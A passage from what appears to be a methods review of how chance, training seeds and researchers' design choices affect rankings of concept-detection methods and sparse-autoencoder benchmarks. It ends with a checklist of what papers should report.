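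Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, used a similar procedure on language model leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, two of 173 models tied for first place with 79.2 percent. In the resamples, these two came first 30.5 and 29.0 percent of the time, and the model listed third did so 26.4 percent of the time. For both leaders, the middle 80 percent of ranks ran from 1 to 6. Xu and colleagues estimate that luck added 0.9 percentage points to the winning score. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, seven of them by less than 0.9 points.

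#### Why ties need special care

The simple bootstrap gives misleading intervals for ranks when several methods are equally good. Chance will still put ten equal methods in some order, and every resample is drawn from the data that produced that order. The method that happened to come last will tend to stay near the bottom, although its true rank is tied for first.

*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) reports simulations in which bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks 98 percent of the time without ties but only 66 percent of the time with them. Xu and colleagues reduce the problem by drawing fewer tasks in each resample, for example 268 out of 500. The extra noise helps keep chance gaps in scores from being mistaken for real differences. No rule for how many tasks to draw is valid in general, though the results didn't depend much on the number in their tests.

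Neuhof and Benjamini build rank intervals from paired tests with Holm's correction. A method's best plausible rank is one plus the number of methods that significantly beat it. Its worst plausible rank is the total number of methods minus the number it significantly beats. These intervals contained the true ranks 98 percent of the time, even with ties. AxBench tested 12 methods, including two based on gradients. If the top three each significantly beat the other nine but not one another, each has an interval from 1 to 3.

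Neuhof and Benjamini also distinguish a method's rank on the tasks already tested from its rank on a new task, and provide a separate interval for the new task. This distinction matters when choosing a detector. With an average lead of 0.013 and a standard deviation of 0.08, the better method would score higher on a new concept only about 56 percent of the time. Testing more concepts would make the average lead more certain but would barely change the 56 percent.

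### What repeated training shows about SAE benchmarks

Most comparisons of detectors train each method once, so they can't measure how much the training seed matters. The best evidence on seeds comes from *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), an audit of SAEBench, the standard set of tests for comparing SAEs. One SAEBench test uses the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues to train classifiers on a few SAE features.

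#### Three kinds of check

Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, so any spread in the scores was noise from the test itself. From this spread, Chanin calculated the smallest difference between two single runs that would be significant at the 5 percent level. With five features, this threshold was 0.008 for the 113-dataset test, which reports accuracy, and 0.012 for an older test with five datasets. With one feature, the thresholds were 0.004 and 0.035.

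The second check used synthetic activations built from 16,384 known features, so Chanin could measure how well each SAE recovered them. Among 35 trained SAEs, those with higher probing scores generally recovered the features better. But one of the tests, which measures how well an SAE can remove a misleading cue from a classifier, ranked a perfect set of features below 11 of the trained SAEs. A test with repeatable scores can still rank methods in the wrong order.

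The synthetic data also showed a ceiling effect. On the simplest tasks, almost every trained SAE reached an accuracy above 0.99 with 16 features, even though the SAEs differed considerably in how well they recovered the true features.

For the third check, Chanin saved snapshots of SAEs during training and tested each snapshot. A useful score should improve as training continues and vary more between SAEs than between neighbouring snapshots. One group contained four SAEs with very different designs, and the other contained four variants of one design, each trained from three seeds.

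#### Winners that change with the seed

On nine of the 34 scores that Chanin examined for the similar SAEs, a different variant scored best with each of the three seeds. A researcher with only one seed would have reported a winner on each of them. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because choosing among the four variants at random for each seed would produce three different winners 37.5 percent of the time, or on about 13 of 34 scores. Chanin therefore treats the nine cases as an illustration.

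A better measure is the share of a score's variation that comes from the variant. This share was more than 20 percent for only seven of the 34 scores. Four of the seven measure basic properties such as how accurately the SAE reconstructs activations. The scores on the 113-dataset test with one feature and with five are also among the seven. The best variant on this test was the same for all three seeds with five features, but different for each seed with 16.

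The tests also agreed much less when the SAEs were similar. The average rank correlation between scores was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs and 0.08, close to no agreement, for the four variants of one design.

#### What carries over to detection methods

The audit ranks SAEs and does not directly test whether DiffMean beats a linear probe or prompting. The 0.008 threshold applies to two SAEs in one test, and it covers only the noise from rerunning that test, not the variation from the choice of datasets. If the differences between two detectors had a standard deviation of 0.08 across datasets, an average lead over 113 datasets would have to be about 0.015 to be significant.

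Rankings are probably still more stable when the methods' scores are far apart. This fits the two AxBench groups, whose membership hardly changes even though the order at the top does. Testing on many datasets should still help too. Chanin credits the reliability of the 113-dataset test to its larger collection of tasks and to cross-validation of the probe's penalty.

Detector comparisons that include SAEs should use several independently trained dictionaries. Suppose the training luck shared across concepts has a standard deviation of 0.005. With 500 concepts and one dictionary, the standard error of a difference rises from 0.0036 to 0.0062, and a lead of 0.013 shrinks from 3.6 standard errors to 2.1. Adding more concepts could not bring the standard error below 0.005.

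### Running every reasonable combination

Researchers' own choices can also change a ranking, and intervals and repeated runs with different seeds don't capture this. To study the effect, researchers can list the defensible options for each choice, run every combination, and report all the rankings. Social scientists call this a multiverse analysis.

In *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021) ranked 13 methods of predicting patients' survival under 288 combinations of choices. They varied the selection of datasets (nine selections from 18 datasets), the performance measure (two options), the way of filling in missing results (four) and the way of averaging (four). Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one combination, and ten came last or tied for last in at least one.

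A researcher could find a flattering result without searching all 288 combinations. When Nießl and colleagues picked the best option for a method one choice at a time, eight methods reached their best possible rank, and most methods needed no more than two changes. But some of the differences in rank were probably noise, because most of the dataset selections contained only eight to ten datasets. A grid should therefore include an interval for each method's rank within each combination.

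#### A grid for concept detection

For detectors, the main choices are the layer rule, the tuning budget and the type of concept. Three layer rules, three budgets and two concept types make 18 combinations. For each method, researchers can report the share of combinations in which it ranks first, along with its best and worst ranks.

The invented example below uses two layer rules and two budgets in one stratum. A budget is the number of settings tried for each trained method at each layer.

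| Layer rule | Settings tried | DiffMean | Linear probe | SAE probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed layer | 1 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| One fixed layer | 20 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Each method's best layer on validation data | 1 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Each method's best layer on validation data | 20 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

DiffMean comes first in three of the four combinations, and the linear probe comes first in the fourth. DiffMean's rank varies from 1 to 3, the linear probe's from 1 to 2, and the SAE probe's from 2 to 3.

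From the first row's settings, changing only the layer rule or only the tuning budget leaves DiffMean in first place, but changing both puts it last. Extra tuning improves the probe relative to DiffMean by 0.01 at the fixed layer but by 0.04 when each method uses its best layer, so the two choices interact. A researcher who varied one choice at a time would wrongly conclude that DiffMean's lead was robust.

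Such interactions occur in practice. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022), which brought this kind of analysis to machine learning, found that claims about which training algorithm is better depend strongly on the learning rate. In another case study, the effects of batch size and learning rate interacted. In the survival benchmark, the choice of averaging method and the way missing results were filled in mattered mainly under one of the two performance measures.

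#### Limits and computing needs

The share of wins depends on which options researchers put in the grid, so it is not a probability. Adding three more budgets at which DiffMean wins would raise its share without adding much information. Researchers should therefore fix the options before they see test scores, and publish the results for every combination as well as the summary. The grid should exclude choosing the layer on the test data, because that isn't defensible.

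Options that answer different questions also belong in separate grids. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), which applies multiverse analysis to studies of political text, separates two types of regression because they estimate different quantities. For concept detection, an SAE feature chosen by its description and one chosen with labels need separate comparisons, since they serve users who have different information. The paper also marks combinations that failed, including one language model that couldn't classify more than half of the texts. Dropping such cases without reporting them would make a method look better than it is.

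For probes on stored activations, the grid needs little extra computing. With 42 layers and 20 penalties, researchers train 840 small probes per concept and save each one's validation and test scores. They can then compare every layer rule and budget by selecting from the saved scores. Prompting needs far more computing per setting, but its scores can be reused for every layer rule. If the full grid is too large, researchers can follow *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, which fits a statistical model to the results of some combinations and uses it to decide which to run next.

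### What to report

Readers can check these sources of uncertainty only if a paper gives enough detail. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), which uses DiffMean directions to predict whether a model's answer is correct, reports the highest AUROC across layers and states that the layer was chosen using the same scores. That AUROC is probably somewhat too high, but readers know why and can allow for it.

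Full layer curves would help even more. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) summarises its curves by the average accuracy over layers, the peak accuracy and the depth of the peak. The peak accuracy has selection bias because it is the best of many test scores, but the average does not. Two methods with the same average and peak could still have curves that cross several times, which only the full curves would show.

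An AUROC above 0.5 is weak evidence that a method has found the concept, so controls are needed. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a probe on a language model with random weights predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. Similarly, in Chanin's audit, an SAE with random weights scored 0.745 on the 113-dataset test, compared with 0.881 for the trained one.

A random direction is a simpler control, as long as it goes through the same layer search as the real methods. For one AxBench concept, a random score has an expected AUROC of 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.07. The best of 32 independent random scores would have an average AUROC of 0.64. A random direction could score even higher if it happened to correlate with the text's genre or writer.

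A bag-of-words baseline controls for vocabulary. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) found that averaging Llama-3-8B's token vectors from before the first layer was enough to detect concepts in texts of a few sentences. This failed on longer texts, where the model's later processing was necessary. On short texts, a high score may therefore reflect only which words the texts contain.

| What to report | Why |
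|---|---|
| The layer rule and the data used to apply it | Choosing a layer on the test data inflates scores, and even a sound rule can favour some methods. |
| Each method's score at every layer | Readers can see whether the order depends on the chosen layer. |
| The number of configurations tried for each method, with the compute and labels used | A method may lead because the researchers tuned it more. |
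| The source of the concepts, and the rule and reasons for any exclusions | The mix of concepts can decide the winner, and exclusions can favour one method. |
| Every method's score on every concept | Readers can run paired tests, resample the concepts and apply their own weights. |
| The number of training seeds and the spread between them | One seed can produce a winner by luck, and more concepts don't remove luck that they all share. |
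| Rank intervals over concepts, and the range of ranks over the grid of choices | A single rank hides near-ties and doesn't show which choices would change the order. |
| Scores for a random direction and a bag-of-words classifier | They show how much of a score could come from the search itself or from vocabulary. |
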